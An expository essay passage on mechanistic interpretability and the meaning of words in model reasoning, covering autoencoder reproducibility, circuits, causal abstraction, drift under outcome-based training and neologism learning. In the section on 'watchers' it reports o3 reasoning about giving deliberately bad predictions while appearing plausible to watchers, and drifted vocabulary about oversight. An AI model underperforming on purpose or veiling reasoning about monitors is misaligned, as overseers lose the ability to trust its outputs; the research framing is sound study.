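The simplest source of rival interpretations is a change of basis, or describing the same state with different coordinates. Suppose one layer of a tiny network stores two numbers. The first, *a*, measures how much a text is about animals, and the second, *b*, how much it is about being indoors. The next layer computes a score for the word "pet" as 4*a* + 2*b*.

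A second network stores *p* = *a* + *b* and *q* = *a* − *b* instead, and its next layer computes 3*p* + *q*.

| Text | *a* | *b* | 4*a* + 2*b* | *p* | *q* | 3*p* + *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat on a sofa | 3 | 2 | 16 | 5 | 1 | 16 |
| A wild horse | 3 | 0 | 12 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| An empty kitchen | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 | −3 | 6 |

The scores agree for every possible text. In general, if the layer's state is *h* and the next layer multiplies it by *W*, one can replace *h* with *Rh* and *W* with *WR*⁻¹ for any invertible *R*, because

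*WR*⁻¹ · *Rh* = *Wh*

In the second network, no single neuron stands for animals. The neuron that holds *p* is equally active for the horse and the kitchen. A probe would still find the animal direction in either network, since *a* = (*p* + *q*)/2. The example therefore counts against labelling neurons but not against labelling directions. It does not show which directions to label, because either pair, *a* and *b* or *p* and *q*, describes the state completely.

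Real networks have less freedom than this wherever they apply a non-linear step to each neuron separately, such as setting negative values to zero. Mixing two neurons would change the result of that step. Swapping two neurons, along with their connections, still leaves the output unchanged. The state that a language model passes from layer to layer has more freedom, because the model's components mostly read it through weighted sums.

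### Different dictionaries from the same data

Sparse autoencoders are supposed to find the right directions by allowing only a few to be active at once. If that requirement determined a unique set of directions, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two on a layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. Both had about 33,000 features and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

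Paulo and Belrose paired each feature in one autoencoder with a counterpart in the other to maximize total similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as shared if the cosine was at least 0.7 for both the direction that detects the feature and the direction that writes it back. Only 42% of features were shared. For a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even with nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

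Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatically generated label scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting when it would be active. Its counterpart in the other autoencoder pointed in an almost unrelated direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.10. A good label therefore does not show that a second training run would find the same feature. The design of the autoencoder also matters, and an older type gave more stable results.

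Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a more reassuring account of the disagreement in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations with different seeds and counted how many of the other 95 contained a match for each feature. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them, though they used a looser matching rule than Paulo and Belrose. Most features appeared in nearly every run, a smaller group appeared in almost none, and few fell in between.

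Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four unstable features for every stable one, because the unstable features were active less often. Even so, switching off the unstable features did far less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than switching off the stable ones. The labels for unstable features also tended to be about spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% of the labels for stable features.

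The unstable features did not recur individually, but the region of activation space they covered together did. This is the pet example on a larger scale, with one run finding *a* and *b* and another finding *p* and *q*, which are different axes for the same plane. For a fieldworker, the nearest parallel would be two dictionaries that divide the same domain differently but both record real distinctions.

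Training sparse autoencoders on more data makes their features somewhat more reproducible. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. The share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2% after 5 million tokens to 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference's at 5 million, so a good reconstruction score is weak evidence that the features are reproducible. Ghosh and colleagues also proved that, with unlimited data, a run on a fixed fraction of the data will converge on the same features as a run on all of it. But the theorem assumes that all the best solutions share a single set of features, which is the point in dispute.

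### Many circuits and more than one algorithm

Researchers often want to know how a model computes an answer as well as which features it has. They look for a circuit, a part of the network that produces some behaviour by itself, and then for the algorithm that the circuit carries out. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the usual standards lead to a single explanation, using networks small enough to check nearly every possibility.

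Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute this as "A or B, and not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The two formulas agree on every input but use different intermediate results, so there should be a fact about which one the network follows.

The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", that matched its activations, and found an average of 536 complete interpretations per circuit. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that might implement them. Both algorithms passed every intervention test, with a combined total of 159 placements.

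Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Networks that had to compute several logical functions at once had fewer interpretations, though the decline levelled off after four functions. Language models do a great many things with the same weights, so they may allow fewer interpretations than these small networks. Méloux and colleagues didn't test a language model, but in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

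However, different circuits can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". Some circuits came from sequences of common tokens and others from sequences of rare ones. The two groups looked specialised, because their connections differed and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. But connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model.

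A negative result like this could mean that the tests were too weak. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small models to follow two different rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and recalling a memorised pair after another. The same tests detected the difference. Their result makes the 85 XOR circuits less worrying, since many may be variants of one mechanism. It doesn't settle the choice between the two XOR algorithms, which differ in what the network computes at intermediate steps.

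### When any algorithm fits any network

To test an algorithm against a network, a researcher needs a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. The researcher translates an activation into variables, changes one of them, translates the result back, and lets the network finish. If the output always matches what the algorithm would give after the same change, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Distributed alignment search, the best method in the tests on cities, uses linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear ones.

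Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some such limit the test is empty. Any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task, provided that four further conditions hold:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output.
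- The steps of the algorithm can be matched to the order of the layers.

Roughly, this is because a sufficiently complicated map can carry out the algorithm itself if an activation preserves the whole input. The map can recover the input, compute the algorithm's answer after the change, and select an activation that makes the network give that answer. Sutter and colleagues consider the conditions reasonable, though they acknowledge that some may fail in particular networks.

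They also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. In the task they used, a model completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and the algorithm first works out the order of the names. With flexible non-linear maps, the algorithm passed 100% of the intervention tests on Pythia models whose weights were still random. Those models could not do the task, so this result goes beyond what the theorem covers. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a non-linear map fitted it almost perfectly from the start. The success of linear maps followed the model's accuracy much more closely.

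The non-linear map resembles the proxy function that swaps London for Everest, because in both cases a compensating adjustment elsewhere keeps the interpretation consistent with the evidence. But the learned map failed when Sutter and colleagues tested it on names that were not in its training examples. A proxy function would have passed, because it is defined for every object.

### What a label leaves open

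Researchers usually name a feature by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly and asking a language model what they have in common. If those texts share more than one property, the label may name the wrong one. Chalmers points out that the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet also responds to other bridges. Another feature, labelled "sycophancy", is active when the model flatters the user. But a model can be sycophantic without representing the idea of sycophancy, so the feature may reflect a habit rather than a concept.

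*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) compares this kind of error with Quine's "gavagai", using the example of the image classifier that learned to attach the word "wolf" to snow. It describes the machine as facing the inscrutability of reference. That seems too pessimistic, because the mistake came from a poor choice of examples and better ones would correct it. A picture of a wolf on grass separates wolves from snow, whereas no observation separates a rabbit from its undetached parts.

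Whether researchers catch such a mistake depends on how they check the label. Feldhus and Kopf group the current methods into five families. Suppose a feature in a language model responds to snow, but its strongest examples all mention wolves and its label is "wolves". The table shows how each family of methods would deal with this label.

| Method | What the researcher does | Would it expose the wrong label? |
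|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Has another model predict from the label when the feature will be active | Only if the test texts include wolves without snow, or snow without wolves |
| Input tests | Compares the feature's response to texts that fit the label and texts that don't | Yes, if the texts include snow without wolves |
| Output tests | Strengthens the feature and checks what the model writes | Probably, if the model starts to write about snow |
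| Similarity | Compares the label with a known correct one | Yes, but a correct label is rarely available |
| Human judgement | Asks people whether the label suits the strongest examples | No, because they see the same misleading examples |

Feldhus and Kopf consider output tests the most rigorous, but found that most automated measures are still correlational. A high simulation score may also reflect the simulator's skill at guessing. They also suggest that a feature might stand for different things at different activation strengths, which could never be discovered from only the examples that activate it most strongly.

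Two results suggest particular caution about label scores. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which autoencoders trained on models with random weights still received plausible automatic labels. When Ghosh and colleagues trained autoencoders on activations chosen for variety rather than at random, label scores were higher in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction and results on several intervention tests were worse. Choosing an autoencoder by its label scores could therefore mean choosing one that describes the model less well.

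### What each restriction assumes

Researchers can rule out many of these rival interpretations by accepting only simple maps, testing on new data, or requiring that interventions succeed. Each restriction relies on something like Lewis's assumption that words refer to natural properties where possible.

Accepting only linear maps excludes maps that contain the algorithm themselves. The network's structure supports this restriction, which Quine could otherwise call a mere preference. The next layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activation, so the network can immediately use any property that a weighted sum can extract. An elaborate map, however, may extract a property that nothing in the network computes. Linearity is therefore a partly factual standard of naturalness, but an incomplete one. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that models store some information non-linearly.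 They also found that linear maps sometimes did better than the model itself, which suggests that these maps can learn part of the task too.

Favoring sparsity is also a way of favoring simple descriptions, and the experiments with different seeds show that it does not lead to a single dictionary. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would work better. They ask whether a researcher should dismiss a completely different explanation because it involves one more neuron.

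Testing on new data rules out maps that fit the training examples by memorising them. A map that handles fifty names correctly and fails on the fifty-first has probably grouped the names arbitrarily. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the map may work on the new cases by the same accident that made it work on the old ones. A researcher who relies on a pass has to assume that untested cases resemble the tested ones.

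Interventions rule out properties that correlate with a state but do not affect the model's answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, distinguishes two standards. A component is necessary if the behaviour disappears without it, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. The name features in GPT-2 small are not necessary in this sense.

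Even a successful intervention depends on assumptions about what the natural units are. *Position* (2026), which calls on researchers to state such assumptions, lists several that usually go unmentioned in patching experiments. One is that the chosen components include every route from input to answer. Another is that the patch does not activate a dormant route that the model would never normally use. If it does, the output may change exactly as predicted even though the interpretation is wrong. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats causal abstraction as necessary but not sufficient for a valid interpretation. It also objects that causal abstraction is an all-or-nothing standard, while real explanations are often partly right.

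### Which rivals matter

Some philosophers deny that there must be one correct interpretation. Williams and colleagues criticise the ambition of "carving neural networks at their joints", which assumes that a network has a single natural division into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and cells without asking which level is the real one. On this view, it is not a problem if a small autoencoder finds one feature for an idea and a larger one splits it into five, because the better division is the one that serves the researcher's purpose.

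This is a good answer to disagreements about detail, but it doesn't cover every case. Méloux and colleagues fixed both the behaviour to explain and the level of description, so their two XOR algorithms are competing accounts of the same thing. They suggest that an explanation may be good enough if it lets people predict and control the system. That is reasonable as long as the predictions concern situations like those already tested.

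The choice between two rival interpretations matters for prediction only if they lead to different expectations about some input or some change to the model. The coordinates *a* and *b* always lead to the same expectations as *p* and *q*, and "rabbit" leads to the same ones as "undetached rabbit part" if every prediction is adjusted to match. The XOR formulas agree on all inputs, but someone who planned to disable the "not both" step would want to know whether the network has one. "Wolf" and "snow" lead to different predictions for a wolf on grass.

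The belief and acceptance interpretations of a model's honesty are of this last kind. An internal state that seems to mean "this is what I believe" could instead mean "the evaluator will accept this", so it needs to be tested on a case where the evaluator would accept a falsehood. If the state tracks what the evaluator would accept rather than what the model is independently known to believe, the belief interpretation is wrong, even if it scored well on earlier tests.

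## Words that a model uses in its own way: drifted and newly taught vocabulary

Some fieldworkers choose to work in nearly the way Quine imagined in his thought experiment of radical translation. In the monolingual approach, the linguist learns the studied language and uses it to talk with its speakers, without an interpreter or a contact language. According to *The monolingual approach in American linguistic fieldwork*, a history of the method, few linguists practise it, though its proponents argue strongly for its value. It is best known from demonstrations in which a linguist starts on an unfamiliar language in front of an audience of linguists.

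The linguist notes many occasions on which speakers use a word, guesses its meaning, then uses it in a new situation and watches how they react. If the linguist called a female antilopine wallaroo *kurdubu*, a speaker would probably correct it to *karndayh*, which would show where *kurdubu* stops applying. The method is slow, and a polite speaker may let a mistake pass. But it suits words for which nobody can trust a dictionary, because it doesn't rely on a translation that might be wrong.

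Models use some words in their own way when they reason. When a model writes "watchers" in its chain of thought, English is both the language under study and the contact language, so the familiar spelling can mislead the reader. The private codes between verbaliser and reconstructor were an extreme case. It is safer to treat such a word as unknown, collect its uses, try it out and look for corrections.

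### Why training might move a word

Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes a chain of thought and an answer, a program checks only the answer, not the wording of the reasoning, and training makes the whole text more likely if the answer is right. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied how far that wording can move away from human language.

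Let P be the probability that people would write a chain of thought *z* and an answer *y* in response to a prompt *x*, and let π be the probability that the model would. Sullivan and Koller define language drift as

drift = average over prompts of Σ P(*z*, *y* | *x*) · ln [ P(*z*, *y* | *x*) / π(*z*, *y* | *x*) ]

The sum runs over all possible texts and is known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the model writes exactly as people do, and it grows as the model becomes less likely to write things that people write. Nobody knows P, so the definition is useful for proofs and not for measurement. Sullivan and Koller prove three theorems about it:

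- Under outcome-based training, drift has no upper limit. However large a value one names, some sequence of model versions exceeds it without the expected reward ever falling.
- Under supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates a fixed set of worked solutions, drift has a finite limit as long as each version fits the solutions at least as well as the one before.
- For any limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher expected reward.

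The proof of the first theorem uses hypothetical models that put increasing probability on a single chain of thought, the one people would be least likely to write, followed by the best answer. This shows that unlimited drift is possible, but not that training is likely to produce it. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a model trained by imitation could in practice drift further than one trained on outcomes.

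The third theorem depends on a peculiarity of the measure, although it seems to mean that readable reasoning lowers performance. Suppose a problem has only two possible write-ups, both in plain English. People write the correct solution 60% of the time and a common mistake 40% of the time.

| Model writes the correct solution | Model writes the mistake | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.31 |
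| 99% | 1% | 1.18 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 2.09 |
| 100% | 0% | infinite |

The drift rises here only because the model stops making a human mistake. The words keep their meanings, and a person might have written either text. A model that maximises its reward always gives the answer most likely to be right, so its drift is infinite by this definition, and any finite limit on drift must lower the reward it can get.

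Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the theorem can hold even if only the answers change. They reply that if people's reasoning on a hard problem leads to a wrong answer, a model that writes the same reasoning and then gives the right answer must be interpreting the reasoning differently. That is fair for problems that everybody gets wrong, but it doesn't cover problems that some people solve correctly and the model solves in the same way, only more often. The theorem therefore does not establish that developers must give up readable reasoning to get better answers. There is some practical evidence of a trade-off, since DeepSeek's developers found that rewarding their R1 model for keeping to one language made its reasoning more readable but slightly lowered its performance.

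### Thirty training runs and a guessing test

Sullivan and Koller also trained three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. They trained each model five times by outcome-based training and five times by imitation, for 30 runs in total. To estimate drift, they cut off each chain of thought at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through, and asked three other small models to guess the final answer without seeing the problem. A guess scored a point if it matched the answer the trained model went on to give, even if that answer was wrong.

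The table gives the legibility of outcome-based runs minus that of imitation runs, summed over the cut-off points. A negative number means outcome-based training made the reasoning harder to follow.

| | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after outcome-based training | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after imitation | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility difference, best versions | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
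| Legibility difference, versions with similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| The same, with sister models as readers | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

Qwen is the exception. Sullivan and Koller explain that, before training, it already reached the right answer on about 61% of problems but often went on to write further questions and answers, so the checking program didn't always credit it. It mostly had to learn when to stop, while Llama and Gemma had to learn to solve the problems. Sullivan and Koller conclude from this difference that drift accompanies new skills. The results fit this, but one exception among three models is weak evidence, because Qwen also differs from the other two in its training data and much else.

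The last row comes from a second test, in which the readers were models from the same family, trained the same way but with a different random seed. For Llama and Gemma, these sister models also had more trouble reading one another after outcome-based training than after imitation. Each run therefore seems to have drifted in its own direction, so we can't safely rely on one sister model to interpret another.

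The guessing test measures whether a reader can predict the conclusion of the reasoning, not whether the reader knows what its words refer to. In one problem, John adopts a dog and takes it to a groomer who charges $100 and offers 30% off. The trained Llama model wrote "The cost of the dog is $100", subtracted $30, and concluded that the grooming cost $70. A reader could easily guess 70 from this, although "the cost of the dog" apparently refers to the price of the grooming. Conversely, reasoning in faultless English would score badly if it left the calculation that determines the answer to the last line.

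A fieldworker wouldn't conclude much from a single use of "the cost of the dog", which may be a slip. In another problem, the same kind of model wrote "2 - 25 = 23" for two fewer than 25. If it did this only once, it made a mistake, but if it regularly put the smaller number first and still got the right difference, it would be using the minus sign by its own rule. A fieldworker would need a collection of uses to tell which.

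### "Watchers", "scoreboard" and "Redwood"

Such a collection exists for one large model. In March 2026, OpenAI, working with the safety lab Apollo Research, described how the vocabulary of its model o3 changed over a stretch of outcome-based training. Across five test scenarios, the researchers checked whether words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" referred to something inside the scenario's story or to oversight and scoring outside it. Early versions of the model rarely used these words. Later versions used them more often, and a growing share of the uses referred to something outside the story. Spotting these words took extensive manual reading, because a word like "watchers" fits into its sentence and is harder to notice than reasoning that has broken down into repetitions of "disclaim" and "illusions".

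*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes o3's reasoning about making deliberately bad predictions while still trying "to appear plausible to watchers—they might run tests". 1a3orn takes "watchers" to mean people who might read the reasoning, but the passage would make equally good sense if the word meant a program that scores the answer.

A linguist would copy out every use of the word, along with the surrounding text, the scenario and the model version. Someone who can't see the version would then sort the uses by what the word must refer to for the passage to make sense. The groups might be guards or colleagues in the story, people who read the reasoning, and programs that score the answer. The linguist would compare versions only after the uses were sorted.

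This comparison has a trap. In the invented figures below, the model's use of the word never changes.

| | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of people watching inside the story | 90 | 10 |
| Of these, how many the model calls "watchers" | 9 | 1 |
| Mentions of oversight outside the story | 10 | 90 |
| Of these, how many the model calls "watchers" | 1 | 9 |
| Share of "watchers" that refers outside the story | 10% | 90% |

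Both versions use "watchers" for a tenth of their mentions of each kind, inside the story and outside it. The share of "watchers" that refers outside the story still rises from 10% to 90%, because the later version mentions outside oversight relatively more often. OpenAI reports that o3 reasoned more about oversight as training went on, so this may explain part of the shift. To find out, the linguist should also count how often each version says "watchers", rather than "monitors" or "graders", when it means outside oversight. If that proportion rises, the model's use of the word has changed.

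Scenarios with a human reader but no scoring program, or the reverse, would separate the remaining senses of "watchers". The researcher could then use the word with the model, as a monolingual fieldworker would, by telling it that the watchers are away today. If the model behaves as it does when told that no program will score its answer, and not as it does when told that nobody will read its reasoning, that is evidence that "watchers" means the scoring program. But the model may understand "watchers" in the ordinary way when someone else writes it and use it differently in its own reasoning.

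The meaning of "Redwood" changed more visibly. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation. METR, which evaluates models, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes wrongly attributed METR's tests to Redwood, and OpenAI comments that the model seems to use the name for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. In the five scenarios, "Redwood" came up more often than "OpenAI". Its uses varied, but most related to deception, evaluation or alignment.

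"Redwood" may have become a general term, as "hoover" did for vacuum cleaners. Or it may still refer to the one organisation, and the model falsely believes that Redwood wrote the tests. Davidson's interpreter faces the same choice between attributing an odd meaning and attributing an odd belief. Telling the model that OpenAI wrote the test could help researchers decide. If the model accepts the correction, it should stop calling the test a Redwood test if it was only mistaken about who wrote it, but it could keep using the name if "Redwood" is a general term.

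### Is drift the default?

In 2026, researchers disagreed about whether outcome-based training changes word meanings by default. Those who think it does argue that the reward doesn't depend on whether a model uses words in their usual senses. They point out that o3's new terms spread before the model had any safety training, and that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason without first imitating readable examples, mixed English and Chinese. They consider the readable reasoning of other models weak evidence against their view, because developers may have trained that reasoning to be readable or started from an older model's readable reasoning.

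The sceptics reply that no other family of models reasons as strangely as o3, including more capable ones that probably had more of this training. They suspect the cause is particular to OpenAI's starting point or methods. They also trace much of the apparent shorthand to human writing. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 abbreviates animal names in long logic puzzles, but "Dg" takes two tokens and "Dog" takes one, so the model seems to be imitating human note-taking rather than saving tokens. Its occasional Chinese contains typing errors of the kind people make on phonetic keyboards. The sceptics also object that if hidden pressure can account for every model whose reasoning is readable, no observation could count against the default view.

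1a3orn lists several possible causes of strange wording and suggests telling some of them apart by removing the odd words. Performance should drop sharply if the words are a more efficient language, but little or not at all if they are habits that training reinforced by accident because they happened to occur in successful attempts. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study by Jose in which removing the illegible parts of models' reasoning did considerable damage. This is some evidence that the illegible parts have a function, but a model may also do worse because the edited text is unlike anything it normally writes.

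The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The evidence for a new machine language is weak, but a few ordinary words with shifted senses are enough to mislead a reader. o3 is a fairly well-documented case of this. It is hard to say whether large models drift like this by default, because outsiders don't know what most developers do to the reasoning. The runs by Sullivan and Koller come closest to a controlled test, since nothing in them rewarded readable wording. Two of the three models became harder to follow.

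### Where "wait" comes from

Reasoning models often write "wait" before they recheck a step, and many people have credited outcome-based training with teaching them this. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traces the word through the training histories of open models, as a historical linguist would trace it through old texts. The study covers 18 outcome-based training runs on models that did not already use the word. Accuracy on competition mathematics rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the runs "wait" stayed below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens. One model went from 10.8% to 91.4% correct and used the word four times in about 2.4 million tokens.

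The word came from training data instead. Of 14 models that did not use it and were then trained on other models' written reasoning, 13 began to use it. In OLMo 3, whose developers have released versions from every stage of training, its frequency rose from 0.04 to 4.03 uses per 1,000 tokens during a middle stage whose data included written reasoning. This supports the sceptics' view of where words come from, at least for this word.

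Later training can still change an inherited word. In OLMo 3, outcome-based training raised the rate of "wait" from 4.9 to 12.4 and eroded its form. The share written "Wait," with a capital and a comma fell from 88.9% to 37.5%, and doubled forms such as "Wait, wait" became more common. Historical linguists see this kind of erosion when human words turn into grammatical markers. A different training recipe, applied to the same starting model, did not make the word more frequent. Kou and colleagues taught a small model to write "wait" by imitation and then gave it outcome-based training. The model stopped using the word, while its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

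They also tested what "wait" signals. They took the opening steps of a solution and made a copy with one arithmetic error. They then had the model continue from each version and checked whether "wait" appeared within two sentences.

| OLMo 3 | Before outcome-based training | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait" follows an error | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| "Wait" follows correct steps | 19.9% | 25.4% |
| Ratio of the two | 2.4 | 2.9 |

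The connection between "wait" and errors grew slightly stronger as the word became more frequent, although Kou and colleagues had predicted that it would disappear. The model also wrote "wait" more often after correct steps. Anyone who reads the word as a sign of doubt therefore has to work out how strongly it signals doubt in each version of the model. Researchers can run this test without an opinion about what the model is thinking, and they could adapt it to "watchers" by varying the oversight instead of the arithmetic.

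Sorting uses by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers often have another model do it. Kou and colleagues checked this on 60 sentences that experts had labelled. The experts' labels showed that the share of sentences in which the model revised its reasoning rose from 1.3% to 15.9% over training. One automatic judge's labels showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, while a second judge's labels showed a rise, as the experts' did.

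### Teaching a model a new word

A researcher who studies a drifted word doesn't know in advance what it means. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, started from the other end. They taught a model a new word for a concept they had chosen, then asked the model what the word meant. The procedure has four steps:

1. Add a new token to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. The token has its own embedding, the list of numbers through which a token enters the network, which starts as a copy of the embedding of an unrelated word.
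2. Train only this embedding and leave the rest of the model unchanged. The examples are ordinary questions followed by "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap, and answers that show the concept, such as flattery or extreme brevity.
3. Ask the model for synonyms of the new word or a description of what such answers are like.
4. Put the synonym or description in the place of the new word and see whether the model behaves in the same way.

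Hewitt and colleagues call the last step plug-in evaluation. It is a substitution test, and it turns a definition into a prediction about behaviour. They report the result as

gap closed = (score with the word or definition − ordinary score) / (score of the training answers − ordinary score)

so 0% means no effect and 100% means that the model matches its training answers. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the definitions by summarising Gemma's replies to a twelve-question questionnaire.

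| Concept | New word | Definition | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The definitions did well on the whole, which is surprising because the model had seen only answers, never a description of any of these concepts. The exception is the frequent use of "like", which a person would find easy to define. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemma's replies used "like" many times without mentioning it, and that the summary did the same instead of describing the pattern.

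The score of 127% is a reason for caution. Under the definition for wrong answers, the model could reply with a random word, a random string of characters or a truncated sentence. Such replies are wrong, but a wrong answer need not be random. The judge scored only how wrong an answer was, so the definition could pass even if it led to a different kind of wrong answer. A stricter test would include cases that distinguish plausible false answers from gibberish.

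### Synonyms that only models recognise

The best-known result came from an informal trial. Hewitt and colleagues had taught Gemma a new word for one-sentence answers, and Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym. They took this for a failure until they asked Gemma to "Give me a lack answer". The average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to a single sentence. When asked for a lack answer to a tiramisu recipe request, Gemma named mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers and added "Repeat". *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, an informal account of the research, adds that Gemma's replies to an explicit request for a single sentence didn't have this clipped tone, so "lack" captured that aspect of the new word better than the researchers' own English did.

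Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. Gemini 2.5 Flash also responded to "lack": its median reply fell from 37 sentences to 4, so the association isn't limited to one small model. However, both models come from Google and may share training data. An odd word alone doesn't seem to produce the effect, because Gemma also gave "record" as a synonym for a one-sentence answer, yet asking for a "record answer" closed 0% of the gap.

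Some of the other synonyms look like synonyms of the embedding's starting word, which training had not fully erased. The embedding for short answers started as a copy of "accurate", and the model's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The embedding for frequent use of "like" started as "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". People might also give a shorter answer if asked for a precise one. Researchers could train the same concept from several starting words and trust only the synonyms that recur. They could also give people the same odd requests to test whether only machines respond to "lack".

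### Obeying a word and knowing it

Someone can follow an instruction that uses a word without being able to say what the word applies to. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, found this in a pilot study of how best to train a new word. They compared two kinds of training on two small Qwen models and three concepts. One used only instructions of the form "Give me a ___ answer". The other asked questions about finished answers, such as what to call the behaviour in an answer, whether the answer contains the concept, which of two answers contains more of it, and which change would remove it.

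They then tested whether the model could recognise the concept in new answers and whether it chose the same answer from a pair when they swapped the order. With words taught by instruction, models failed in 11 of 12 combinations of model, concept and training method. With words taught by questions, every model passed for every concept, although one of 18 runs fell just short. Training by questions resembles the tests, so its success is less informative than the failure of training by instruction. A model can evidently respond to a word with the right behaviour without being able to apply the word to examples. The substitution test of Hewitt and colleagues would not detect this, because it measures only behaviour.

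A word should also combine with other words. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, taught Mistral 7B the word "~kidmode" for answers suited to schoolchildren. In their examples, a "not ~kidmode" answer was more technical than a "~kidmode" one, and an "anti-~kidmode" answer even more so, so the model seems to have learned a scale with two directions. Combining "~kidmode" with a word for short answers worked less well. "~kidmode" closed 69% of the gap in suitability for children when used alone, but only 23% when used with the other word.

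When Park and colleagues asked what "~kidmode" answers were like, the model sometimes invented words, including "poornessily", which it explained as making things simple and easy for everyone to understand. They suspect these words were failed attempts to write "~kidmode". They left the invented words for later work, so we don't know whether asking for a "poornessily" answer would have any effect.

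New words are most useful for concepts that English does not name. Hewitt and colleagues taught Gemma a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to an ordinary answer. With the new word, Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. No person could easily say what those answers have in common, so researchers would learn something new from a good definition by Gemma. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* cautions that nobody has worked out when such self-descriptions can be expected to work.

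A researcher could also use substitution to test what a drifted word means. They could take passages in which o3 wrote "watchers", replace the word with "graders" in one copy and "people reading this" in another, and let the model continue from each. The better gloss is the one that changes the model's later decisions least from those in the original. The researcher would also need a third copy with a neutral near-synonym such as "observers", because new wording may change what the model does next even when the meaning stays the same.
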